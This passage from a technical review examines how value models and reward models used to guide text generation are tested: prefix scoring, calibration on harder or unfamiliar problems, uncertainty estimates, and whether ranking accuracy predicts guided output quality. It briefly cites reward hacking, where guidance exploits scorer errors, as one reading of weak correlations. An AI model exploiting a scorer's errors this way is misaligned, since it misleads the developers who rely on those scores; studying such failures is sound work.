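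Identical openings lower the agreement rate further. If two replies begin with the same 5 tokens, any scorer must give those openings the same score, and the agreement formula counts a tie as a failure. If a fifth of the pairs tie this way and the rest are like the example, an exact value model reaches only 62%. A 60% agreement rate therefore cannot show that a scorer is bad without an estimate of what a perfect scorer would achieve on the same pairs.

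The formal definition has a different problem, because it accepts ties. Suppose opening s can lead to final scores of 1 or 0, and opening s′ leads to 0.5. The definition requires s to score at least as high as s′ because s can lead to 1, and no higher than s′ because s can lead to 0, so the two must have equal scores. Openings of the same length usually have overlapping ranges of final scores, so most of them would have to share a score, and the scores could not guide the choice between them. For responses of equal length, a model that returns 0 for every opening satisfies the definition, although its agreement rate would be 0%. The proof that score consistency leads to the best response works only if ties are broken in that response's favour.

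### Comparing predictions with sampled continuations

A more direct test of a value model uses the definition of value:

1. Choose a prefix and record the value model's prediction.
2. Have the base model finish the prefix n times, with the sampling settings it will have in use.
3. Score each finished response with the reward model.
4. Compare the average of these scores with the prediction.

Suppose the prediction is 1.8 and four continuations score 1.2, 0.4, 2.0 and 0.8. Their average is 1.1 and their standard deviation is 0.68, so the standard error of the average is 0.68 / √4 = 0.34. The gap of 0.7 is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence of a prediction error with so few samples. If 64 continuations had the same average and spread, the standard error would be 0.085 and the gap would clearly reflect a real error.

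Measuring the difference between two candidate tokens takes more samples. With the same spread, a standard error of 0.05 requires about 370 continuations of each token. Sampling noise also inflates the measured error, so even an exact value model would appear to have a typical error of 0.17 with 16 continuations per prefix. Testers can correct for this by subtracting the squared standard error from the average squared gap.

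Most published versions of this test use reasoning problems, where the final answer is scored as right or wrong. *VinePPO* (2024) compared the predictions of the value network from PPO training with the average score of 256 continuations from each reasoning step. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the average started low and rose to only 65% during training. Sampling noise explains part of the shortfall, since for a step with a 50% chance of success, even exact predictions would fall within that margin only about 89% of the time. But the network also gave high ratings to some steps that had almost no chance of success. *VinePPO* also tested whether the network could pick the best of five possible next steps from the same prefix, which is closer to what guidance requires.

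*ExTra* (2026) tests whether a model's uncertainty about its next tokens predicts success, using 16 continuations for each of 600 prefixes from 22 mathematics problems. Its main measure is the rank correlation within each problem, so recognising easy problems does not raise the result. *TPPO* (2026) checks whether the predicted value and the sampled average move in the same direction between two points in a response. If the predicted value rises while the sampled average falls, the value model has given credit to a passage that made success less likely, but this does not identify which tokens were responsible.

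Nikulkov ran a test on preference data that took less compute, using only the one ending that the dataset provides for each prefix. A single ending is weak evidence about its prefix, but many together can reveal a pattern. His retrained model's errors shrank as responses progressed, and when it predicted a high score, the final score tended to be even higher. If the predictions were exact values, the final scores would not tend to exceed them in this way. Reliability diagrams, which group prefixes by predicted value, show the same kind of fault in predicted probabilities.

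The results of these tests depend on the prefixes and continuations used. A scorer can be accurate on endings from a preference dataset but inaccurate on the base model's endings. A fair test also needs some prefixes generated under guidance, like those some methods collect for retraining.

### Error against the reward model and error against people

With a reward model as the judge, the continuation test measures only part of the error that matters:

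prediction − average true reward = (prediction − average reward-model score) + (average reward-model score − average true reward),

where all the averages are over the base model's continuations of the prefix. Suppose a value model predicts 1.1 for a prefix that usually leads to long, apologetic replies, and the reward model's average score for those replies is also 1.1. The test finds no error. If the reward model overrates such replies by 0.6, the average true reward is 0.5, and sampling more continuations will not reveal the difference.

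Measuring the second part requires people to judge finished continuations. A tester could complete two candidate prefixes many times and have people compare the completions in pairs, one from each prefix. After 100 comparisons, each prefix's share of wins has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50% by two standard errors takes 400 comparisons for each pair of prefixes, which may be why the larger tests rely on reward models or AI judges.

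A model's prefix scores can become better predictions of its final scores while those final scores become less accurate. In one of Nikulkov's experiments, a strong penalty on the gap between prefix and final scores cut the average squared gap from 11.41 to 0.23, but it also lowered the model's accuracy in ranking complete responses from 92.6% to 72.8%.

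## Calibration on unfamiliar text

A scorer can rank every good response above every bad one and still predict success far too often. Scores that are accurate on familiar text can also be badly wrong on harder problems or on text from a different source.

### Measures of calibration and ranking

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts predicted probabilities into bins, often ten of equal width, and plots the share of successes in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated scorer's points lie on the diagonal. If the predictions in a bin average 0.85 but only 60% of the responses succeed, the point falls below the diagonal and the scorer is overconfident in that range.

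The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |average prediction − success rate|.

The Brier score is the average of (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0. It improves when predictions are better calibrated or separate successes from failures more sharply. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half.

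The table compares two scorers on five responses to one prompt.

| Response or measure | Correct? | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Response 2 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Response 3 | No | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Response 4 | No | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Response 5 | No | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE | | 0.55 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Scorer A ranks responses perfectly, but its predictions average 0.95 when only 40% of the responses are correct. Scorer B gives every response the average success rate, so it has no calibration error but is useless for choosing between responses. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports expected calibration error (ECE) but compares scorers by the Brier score and a similar logarithmic measure.

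### When order is enough

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so best-of-five returns a correct response with scorer A but chooses at random with scorer B. A rule that accepts any response scoring above 0.9 depends on the scores' actual values, and with scorer A it would accept all five responses, including the three wrong ones.

Exponential reweighting depends on the gaps between scores. Scorer A's highest and lowest scores differ by 0.08, while the true values differ by 1. At guidance strength 5, that gap changes the odds between the two responses by a factor of 1.5 instead of 148, so guidance would be much too weak. But if a scorer overrated every candidate by exactly 0.3, its ECE would be 0.3 and exponential reweighting would still produce the right text, because the constant cancels.

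Methods that multiply by the predicted probability itself, as FUDGE does, are sensitive to different errors. Doubling every probability has no effect on them, but adding 0.3 to predictions of 0.1 and 0.4 reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 1.75. The same expected calibration error (ECE) can therefore harm one method but not another.

### Preference scores have no fixed zero

The Bradley-Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't determine the constant offset in each prompt's scores. This offset is harmless for methods that also compare responses to the same prompt, but a threshold shared across prompts could reject every good answer to one prompt and accept every bad answer to another.

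Agnihotri and Kapoor tested treating σ(r), the sigmoid of a single response's reward, as the probability that the response is correct. The scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model implied a 90% success rate on answers that were right 47% of the time. After calibration on 100 labelled answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.455 to 0.073. The AUROC was still only 0.71, because rescaling the scores does not improve how they rank the answers.

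The spread of scores also varies by prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 base-model responses to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with the responses' ranks. The relationship differed between prompts, so the same guidance strength can have a much larger effect on some prompts than on others. Some variation would occur even with exact rewards, because some prompts have more varied responses than others.

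### A judge that became overconfident on hard problems

Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model adapted to answer multiple-choice questions about a response, such as whether its final answer is correct. They calibrated its probability p with a Platt fit, which has two parameters:

calibrated probability = σ(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b).

They fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had given to mathematics problems. They then kept both fixed and used the judge as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

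On the full set of training problems, the judge had an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 0.074, and its average prediction was slightly below the true accuracy. The model was also trained on only the 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these, the judge overestimated accuracy, with an average prediction of 0.28 against a true accuracy of 0.17. Its ECE was 0.11, and its AUROC was still 0.89.

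According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the two parameters did not transfer to a set of hard problems where 83% of the answers were wrong. The change in the mix of right and wrong answers may explain most of the error. In the data used for the fit, 36% of answers were correct, which is odds of 0.56. On the hard problems the odds were 0.20, or 2.7 times lower. If the judge separated right from wrong answers equally well in both sets, a score of 0.5 on the fitting data should become 0.27 on the hard problems. The judge's AUROC supports that assumption, since it was 0.877 on the fitting data and about the same on the hard problems. AUROC does not reveal a change in the mix because it always compares one right answer with one wrong answer.

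A judge with a high AUROC can also misrank answers to the same prompt, since recognising easy problems raises AUROC. In groups of eight answers from the full training set with exactly one correct, the judge gave the correct answer the highest score 59.3% of the time. Chance would give 12.5%, but best-of-8 selection would still choose a wrong answer in about two in five of those groups.

Whether the fit transferred to other subjects depended on the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the fits from mathematics, without new labels, to their own judge and to a second judge that used the original language model's ordinary token probabilities.

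| Subject | Adapted judge: ECE before → after | Ordinary judge: ECE before → after |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| Code (MBPP+) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 |

In all four subjects, the fit improved the adapted judge's calibration and worsened the ordinary judge's. The adapted judge was still overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs it originally scored above 0.9 were correct. Refitting on 100 labelled programs lowered its ECE on code to 0.090.

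This evidence applies only indirectly to guided generation, because the judge scored complete answers from a model in training, not text written under guidance. But any guided system that uses a threshold chosen on easier questions would have the same calibration problem.

### Process reward models on competition mathematics

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, measured how well a 7-billion-parameter process reward model was calibrated on unfinished solutions. They had six language models continue each partial solution several times, then compared the share of correct endings with the reward model's score. They took the recalibration data from the MATH training set and used AIME, a harder competition, as the unfamiliar test. The table shows three of the six language models.

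| Model continuing the solution | ECE on MATH-500 | ECE on AIME | ECE on AIME after recalibration | Same, with bins weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.284 | 0.078 | 0.399 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.283 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.126 |

Most of the original errors were overestimates. Part of the gap arises because Zhang and colleagues built the scorer to judge whether steps are correct, not to predict whether the final answer will be correct. The scorer also has no information about which model will write the rest of the solution. The errors still matter to a developer who uses the scores as success probabilities.

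Standard recalibration methods, including temperature scaling, apply one correction function to every score. Park and colleagues found that these often helped with weak models, whose chances of success the scorer consistently overrated, but typically failed on AIME. Their method retrains the scorer's final layer to predict several quantiles of the success rate. This greatly reduced the ECE on AIME, but the last column shows that large errors remained in some bins. Those bins contain few predictions, so they have little weight in the ECE.

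*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) reports a smaller improvement with the same scorer and the same six models. Its version of quantile regression left an ECE of 0.42 to 0.55 on AIME. Its new method, based on optimal transport, learns a whole distribution of success rates from the scorer's internal representation. This method left an ECE of 0.30 to 0.42 for five models and 0.09 for the sixth, a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never solves an AIME problem, so predicting failure is nearly always right. The two papers report different errors before recalibration, so their improvements are not directly comparable. Ma and colleagues note that their method cannot fix a scorer's poor ranking and is sensitive to unfamiliar problems.

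Park and colleagues also showed what overconfidence costs when scores determine how many responses to draw. If each response succeeds with probability p, the program needs the smallest N for which

1 − (1 − p)^N ≥ C,

where C is the desired chance of at least one success. For C = 0.99, a true p of 0.1 requires 44 responses. If the scorer predicts 0.6, the program draws only six, and the real chance of a success is 47%.

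With the original scores and a maximum of 64 responses, the program drew barely more than one response per problem. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, its accuracy was 75.7%, almost the same as for a single response, while ordinary best-of-64 reached 86.4%. Recalibrating the scores raised the program's accuracy to 85.7% using 31% of the responses. The original process reward model chose the final answer in all these cases, so the difference came from the scale of the scores. On AIME, the recalibrated version used 91% to 100% of the maximum number of responses, so it saved little.

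### One verifier, two sources of candidates

Calibration can also change when the tasks and the scorer stay the same. In *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs that call several software tools. The same model, given different instructions, served as a verifier. It wrote a checklist from the tools' documentation and scored each program from 1 to 10. In the refinement method, the model revised its program according to the failed checklist items until the score reached 10 or stopped improving, for at most five rounds. In the selection method, it wrote five programs independently and kept the one with the highest score.

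The table gives the results for Gemma-4-26B, with scores divided by 10 to serve as probabilities.

| Measure | Refined candidates | Independently sampled candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| ECE | 0.165 | 0.210 |
| Success rate at the top score | 87% | 77% |

The difference was greatest in travel planning, where Gemma rarely wrote a correct program unaided. The selected program failed in all 13 sets of independent samples that contained a program with the top score. When correct programs are this rare, even a small rate of false approvals can make most approved programs wrong.

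Refinement stops when a program gets the top score, so that score must be reliable. Selection chooses among candidates by score, so all their scores must rank them reliably, and Gemma's middle scores did not. Even among refined candidates, 60% of the programs scored near 6 worked, but none of those scored near 8 did. Selection succeeded on 50% of tasks, no better than a single attempt, while refinement succeeded on 85%. Better calibration cannot explain the whole difference, because refinement also used the verifier's item-by-item feedback to fix the programs.

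In this experiment, revising text to satisfy the verifier made the verifier's high scores more trustworthy, but that depends on its criteria being right. When LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the documentation with wrong ones, the checklist required the wrong names, and refinement lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 60% to 42%.

### Uncertainty estimates for reward models

A single reward score does not show how much training data supports it. A common remedy is an ensemble of reward models, which uses the average score r as the estimate and the standard deviation u of the scores as a measure of uncertainty. The interval for a response is r ± k · u, where the developer chooses k. If the intervals of two responses do not overlap, the ensemble's ranking of them counts as confident.

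The undetermined constant complicates this method. If one member scores everything 5 points higher than another, the standard deviation of their scores is large even though they agree on every comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026) therefore adds a training penalty that keeps the scores centred on zero. However, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data and found that they differed by more than fixed offsets.

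*RewardUQ* compared four methods of estimating uncertainty: two kinds of ensemble, random dropout of network units, and a Bayesian final layer. All four had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 in calibration tests on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. No method was best throughout, and starting from a model already tuned for reward prediction often mattered more than the choice of method. The errors in the upper and lower bounds were below 0.01, but that measure counts only bounds on the wrong side of the observed rate, so an interval from 0 to 1 would have no error. *RewardUQ* partly compensates with a second measure that rewards confident correct choices. It did not test whether the uncertainty estimates improve generated text.

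The members of an ensemble can also all make the same mistake on unfamiliar text. If they all learned from the training pairs that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a long, empty answer, and their agreement will make the score look certain.

Low calibration errors on benchmarks also need careful interpretation. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict a distribution over quality ratings. On RewardBench, the best version improved on the baseline in both accuracy (90.9% versus 69.6%) and ECE (5.2% versus 26.7%). *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3%, but it fitted the calibration parameters to half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. That result shows that two parameters can correct the scale on familiar data, but it gives no evidence about other data.

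### Building a test that exposes overconfidence

A useful test set includes topics absent from the calibration data, with results reported separately for each topic. It also groups prompts by how often the base model succeeds, because underconfidence on easy prompts can cancel overconfidence on hard ones in an overall average. Each group needs enough labels, because with 200 responses spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated scorer would show an expected calibration error of about 0.07 from sampling noise alone.

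Scoring responses from several language models can reveal a reward model's bias towards one model's style. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates that a reward model gave to different language models with those implied by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. The reward model overvalued some models' responses. This check needs no new labels, but it covers only models that already have ratings, and it measures average bias without identifying which responses were misjudged.

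Testing calibration requires outputs from the guided system, because selection can make the scorer poorly calibrated even when every candidate comes from the base model. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the scorer gives some responses 0.9 and the rest a low score.

| Prompts | Responses scored 0.9 | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% |

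Among single responses scored 0.9, 90% are correct, so the scorer appears calibrated at that score. With best-of-32, nearly every hard prompt also yields a response scored 0.9. Hard prompts then supply about half of the selected responses with that score, up from a ninth, and overall accuracy at that score falls to 73%. A threshold chosen on single responses would therefore accept more errors than intended, even if a conformal method set it from labelled examples.

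Random samples can still miss rare failures, so testers also search for them deliberately. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, do this with guided generation. To find good responses with low scores, they take a language model trained to write preferred responses and guide it much as ARGS does, but towards low scores. To find bad responses with high scores, they train a second model on reversed preferences and guide it towards high scores. A rewritten good response counts as a failure if it scores below the original rejected response, and a rewritten bad response counts as one if it scores above the original preferred response.

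The search found more misjudged good responses than random edits or prompts based on chosen attributes did, and about as many misjudged bad ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the rewritten responses were still good or bad, so some apparent failures may be mistakes by those two models.

Adding the failures to the training data with corrected labels increased one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. The retrained reward models were on average less affected by padding, repetition and misspellings, but slightly more affected by capital letters. On ordinary test pairs, accuracy changed from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each accuracy was measured on 512 examples, with a standard error of about 2 points.

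A deliberate search shows that certain failures exist but not how often they will occur in use. Testers should therefore keep these failures separate from the random samples they use to estimate calibration. They also need to repeat the search after retraining, since Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that it cannot find every failure.

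## Whether test accuracy predicts the quality of guided text

Developers usually choose a scorer by its ranking accuracy, because they can measure it quickly and without generating any text. That makes sense only if the scorers that rank held-out pairs best also lead to the best guided text. Researchers check this by ordering several scorers by accuracy and by the quality of the text they guide, then comparing the two orders. One measure of agreement is Kendall's coefficient, the share of scorer pairs that both orders rank the same way minus the share they rank oppositely. It is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

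### Policy accuracy

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test for token-level guidance. It studies personalisation, where a scorer has to learn one user's preferences. Most of the methods it compares share a reward model across users and fit a small part of it to each user. LoRE, for example, gives each response several basic scores and learns how much weight each user puts on them. MPU, a simpler baseline, fits a small separate network to each user. A "global" reward model, trained on all users' preferences together, shows how well a scorer does without personalisation.

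On TLDR, a dataset of preferences between summaries, a scorer with 135 million parameters guided base models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters for 31 test users. A scorer with 0.5 billion parameters guided base models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on PRISM, a dataset of conversations with assistants (139 test users), and Pref-LaMP, a new dataset of paper titles (126 test users). The experiments used the guidance method ARGS and always chose the token with the highest total score.

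Rezk and colleagues introduced policy accuracy to test the whole guidance rule instead of the reward model alone. They add up the guided score over all the tokens of an existing response y:

s(y) = sum over tokens of [log p(token | prefix) + λ · r(prefix + token)].

Policy accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher s, which is its total log-probability plus λ times its total reward. Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −42 and a reward of 6, and the rejected response has −38 and 3. At λ = 1, their values of s are −36 and −35, so the ranking is wrong. At λ = 2, they are −30 and −32, so the ranking is correct.

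The table gives results on TLDR, in per cent.

| Scorer | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M base model | 360M | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| MPU | 76.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Global reward model | 73.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Base model alone | – | 62.0 | 61.6 | 64.6 |

LoRE and MPU differ by 6 points in ranking accuracy but by 26 to 31 points in policy accuracy. Across all the methods, Kendall's coefficient between the two accuracies was 0.31 for the smallest base model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger ones. LoRE's policy accuracy barely changes with the base model, which suggests that its rewards outweighed the base model's probabilities when the two were added.

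MPU's guidance ranked the pairs less accurately than the base model did alone. Part of this gap may come from how the scores are calculated. Rezk and colleagues score the base model by its average log-probability per token, but guided scores are sums, which favour short responses. A guided rule with λ close to zero would therefore not reproduce the base model's accuracy.

On PRISM, Kendall's coefficient was between 0.17 and 0.29. The global reward model had the highest ranking accuracy, 77.9%, compared with 68.4% for VPL, one of the personalised methods, but their policy accuracies were within 2 points for every base model. LoRE's advantage on TLDR did not carry over to PRISM, where its policy accuracy was only about 57%.

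### Comparison with titles that users wrote

Policy accuracy still concerns fixed responses written by someone else. A rule can rank two existing texts correctly and yet produce something the user would not have written when it builds a text token by token. Pref-LaMP allows a direct comparison because it includes the user's own text. For each researcher's abstract, the preferred response is the title the researcher gave it, and the rejected response is the title of another paper with a similar abstract. Rezk and colleagues first tried rejected titles written by a language model, but a simple classifier could identify those as machine-written without learning anything about preferences.

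Each method then writes a title for the abstract. ROUGE-1 scores this title from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with the author's title.

| Method | Ranking accuracy (%) | ROUGE-1, 0.5B base model | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 85.0 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 65.6 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg, a variant of MPU | 67.3 | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
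| LoRE-Alt, a variant of LoRE | 85.0 | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| No guidance | – | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

The global reward model and LoRE differed by almost 20 points in ranking accuracy, but the titles they guided were equally close to the authors' own. LoRE-Alt ranked pairs as well as the global model but produced much worse titles, and its results varied widely between training runs. Across methods, ranking accuracy correlated weakly and negatively with ROUGE-1, with Kendall's coefficient between −0.11 and −0.15. Policy accuracy predicted ROUGE-1 no better, with coefficients between −0.02 and −0.16.

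The last two rows use no reward model. Rezk and colleagues put eight of the user's past preferences into the prompt, either picked at random or retrieved as the most relevant to the new abstract. With base models of 3 billion parameters or more, both versions beat every guided method, and at 7 billion the retrieved examples led by almost 3 points. Below 3 billion, the best guided methods were ahead. The comparison favours prompting as the base model grows, because a larger base model can make better use of examples, while the scorer stayed at 0.5 billion parameters.

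### How strong this evidence is

The correlations are based on few methods. Eight have both accuracies on TLDR, and when two rankings of eight items are unrelated, Kendall's coefficient still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The reported values are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The same is true of the negative values on Pref-LaMP, which Rezk and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking, in which guidance exploits errors in the scorer.

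The PRISM figures are also noisy. To save computation, Rezk and colleagues used one test pair per user, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 4 points. The global reward model's ranking accuracy was 77.9% on those pairs but 64.5% on all the available test pairs. Random error in both accuracies makes a real correlation look weaker than it is.

The scorers were small, and some had been modified. The released version of PReF, another personalised method, compares two responses at a time, so Rezk and colleagues had to rebuild it to score a single response. Larger scorers might show a clearer relationship.

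The global reward model, LoRE and MPU-Avg had ROUGE scores within 0.05 points of one another for every base model, which would be surprising if three differently trained scorers were each changing many tokens. On this dataset, Rezk and colleagues chose the scorer's weight, λ, by a combination of ROUGE-1, fluency and policy accuracy, which could have led to weights so small that the scorers rarely affected which token was chosen. If so, the similar scores are weak evidence of how well each scorer would guide text at a higher weight. They would still show that better ranking did not make a higher weight worthwhile.

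Pref-LaMP's pairs may not test personal taste. A rejected title describes a different paper, so a scorer can often choose correctly by checking which title fits the abstract. This would explain why the global model, which has no information about the user, reached 85% accuracy.

Word overlap is a narrow measure of quality. "Learning to rank with noisy labels" and "Robust ordering from unreliable annotations" could both be titles for the same paper, but they have no words in common. Rezk and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's internal representations, and got broadly similar results. Both measures still score each generated title against a single reference title, as if it were the only right answer.

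Most of these scorers learned from complete responses, but ARGS applied them to prefixes, where earlier tests found agreement with preferences close to chance. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it fully explains the results. They also tested GenARM, whose reward model is trained to score individual tokens. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, GenARM's ROUGE-1 was 45.2, slightly below the 45.5 without guidance. This result covers only one method on one dataset, so better prefix scores might still help.

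### Closer links for complete responses

Studies that benchmark reward models have found a stronger relationship when the scorer only has to choose among finished responses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one right response out of four. They then used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. The correlation between a model's average score on the test and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models that scored higher on its test gave larger best-of-N gains in code and mathematics.

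The figure of 0.87 depends on two choices. First, Malik and colleagues deliberately drew the 16 candidates from a fairly weak 8-billion-parameter model. Stronger models answered so many questions correctly that the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on the seven benchmarks stopped correlating with one another. Second, they tested reward models that varied widely in quality. They list both results for 17 of their own reward models, and the correlation across those 17 is 0.92. It is 0.66 without the three models they trained on reversed preferences to get poor scorers for comparison.

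Developers usually choose among reasonably good scorers, where it is harder to predict text quality from test accuracy. *R-Align* (2026) compared reward models that all had accuracies between 73% and 76% on one benchmark. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the quality of the language models trained with them.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, controlled the size of the errors by training ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect scorers, then computed the accuracy and the loss of true reward for each of the 90 pairs. Kendall's coefficient between accuracy and the result was 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO training. Scorers with similar accuracy led to quite different losses.

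How well accuracy predicted quality also depended on the prompts in the test. Wen and colleagues found that best-of-N performance on mathematics problems had a rank correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code and 0.28 with accuracy on safety prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, accuracy on prompts like the training prompts predicted improvement much better than accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, which correlated negatively with improvement.

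Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations and compared its measures with human votes. For each of 8,000 prompts, nine reward models scored the same 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers paired each reward model's highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with a rejected response from the same 16. They trained one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs using DPO, a method that learns directly from preferences, and then collected 12,190 blind votes on Chatbot Arena. Ranking accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

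With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures across many types of prompt, and the best-scoring measure in a large set tends to do worse on new data. The result concerns trained models, not best-of-N, although the reward models were used to choose among complete responses.

In personalisation, the evidence is weaker even for complete responses. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write two good answers to each of 2,830 questions, one covering the points that the particular user cared about and one avoiding them. Across six reward models, the Spearman rank correlation between accuracy on these pairs and best-of-16 results was 0.26. For PPO it was 0.37. With only six models, correlations between unrelated rankings would have a standard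 deviation of 0.45, though Ma and colleagues describe the relationship as strong. The least accurate model, at about 54%, came second in best-of-16.

They put more emphasis on NDCG, which gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. It was 0.92 for best-of-16. Random orders of six models would average about 0.70, and most of the gain over that average comes from the one model that was first in both rankings. Two older personalised test sets did worse on every measure, so the new benchmark may be an improvement, but six models are too few to show how well it predicts the results.

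| Work | Scorers | Use of the scorer | Result measured | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | Pearson 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | Loss of known reward | Pearson 0.75, Kendall 0.66 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO training | Loss of known reward | Pearson 0.64, Kendall 0.47 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO training | Human votes | Pearson 0.77 |
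| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Language-model judge | Spearman 0.26 |
| Rezk and colleagues, TLDR | 8 | Token guidance | Policy accuracy | Pearson 0.11 to 0.41, Kendall 0.08 to 0.31 |

Kendall's coefficient is usually smaller than the other two on the same data, so only rows that use the same measure can be compared.

### Why the link can fail for tokens

When a scorer chooses between two complete responses, its accuracy largely determines the result. Suppose half of the base model's responses are good. Best-of-two returns a good response whenever both candidates are good, which happens a quarter of the time. Half the time exactly one is good, and the method returns it if the scorer ranks the pair correctly. With ranking accuracy a, the chance of a good result is

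0.25 + 0.5 · a,

or 55% for a = 0.6 and 65% for a = 0.8. The relationship is exact if the tester measures a on pairs of the base model's own responses to the prompts in use. With more candidates, accuracy among the highest-scoring responses matters more, but the scorer is still doing the task that the test measured.

Token guidance depends on how much the scores differ between prefixes one token apart, and on how accurate the scorer is on guided text. Two scorers with the same ranking accuracy can differ in both respects.

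Malik and colleagues found a similar difference between selection and training. Of the 17 reward models, those built on Llama Instruct scored highest on *RewardBench 2* and gave the best results in best-of-16 selection. But when used to train a different language model, Tulu, with PPO, they raised its average score only from 54.1 to between 54.5 and 56.4. Reward models built on Tulu raised it to about 60, including one that scored only 49.8 on the benchmark. PPO changes the base model's weights, so it is only an analogy for guidance, but it also produces text that the scorer was not tested on.

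*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), by contrast, found that language-model judges that were better at choosing among complete responses also tended to be better at guiding beam search. It recommends testing judges on complete responses instead of with beam search, which takes more computation, unless the judges are specialised in reasoning steps. A general-purpose language model may handle unfinished text better than a small reward model trained only on complete responses.

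Selection can fail even when the reward model scores only complete responses. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, used personalised best-of-N on paper titles from the collection that Pref-LaMP draws on, and measured quality by word overlap with the author's title. A reward model trained on all users' data did no better than random selection with up to 30 candidates. Across each user's titles, its scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with quality, but among candidates for the same prompt, the correlation was negative for 46% of prompts.

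Zhang and He use the approximation

average quality ≈ μ + ρ · σ · c · √(ln N),

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the candidates' quality, ρ is the correlation between score and quality, and c is a constant. If ρ is negative for a prompt, drawing more candidates makes the result worse, so good and bad prompts can cancel out. Choosing candidates by their actual word overlap gave steadily better titles as N grew, so the failure came from the scorer and not from a shortage of good candidates.

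### Judging text with the scorer that guided it

Many papers on guidance report how much the reward rises, using the reward model that did the guiding. This evaluation is circular. A score is the true reward plus an error, so

gain in score = gain in true reward + gain in error.

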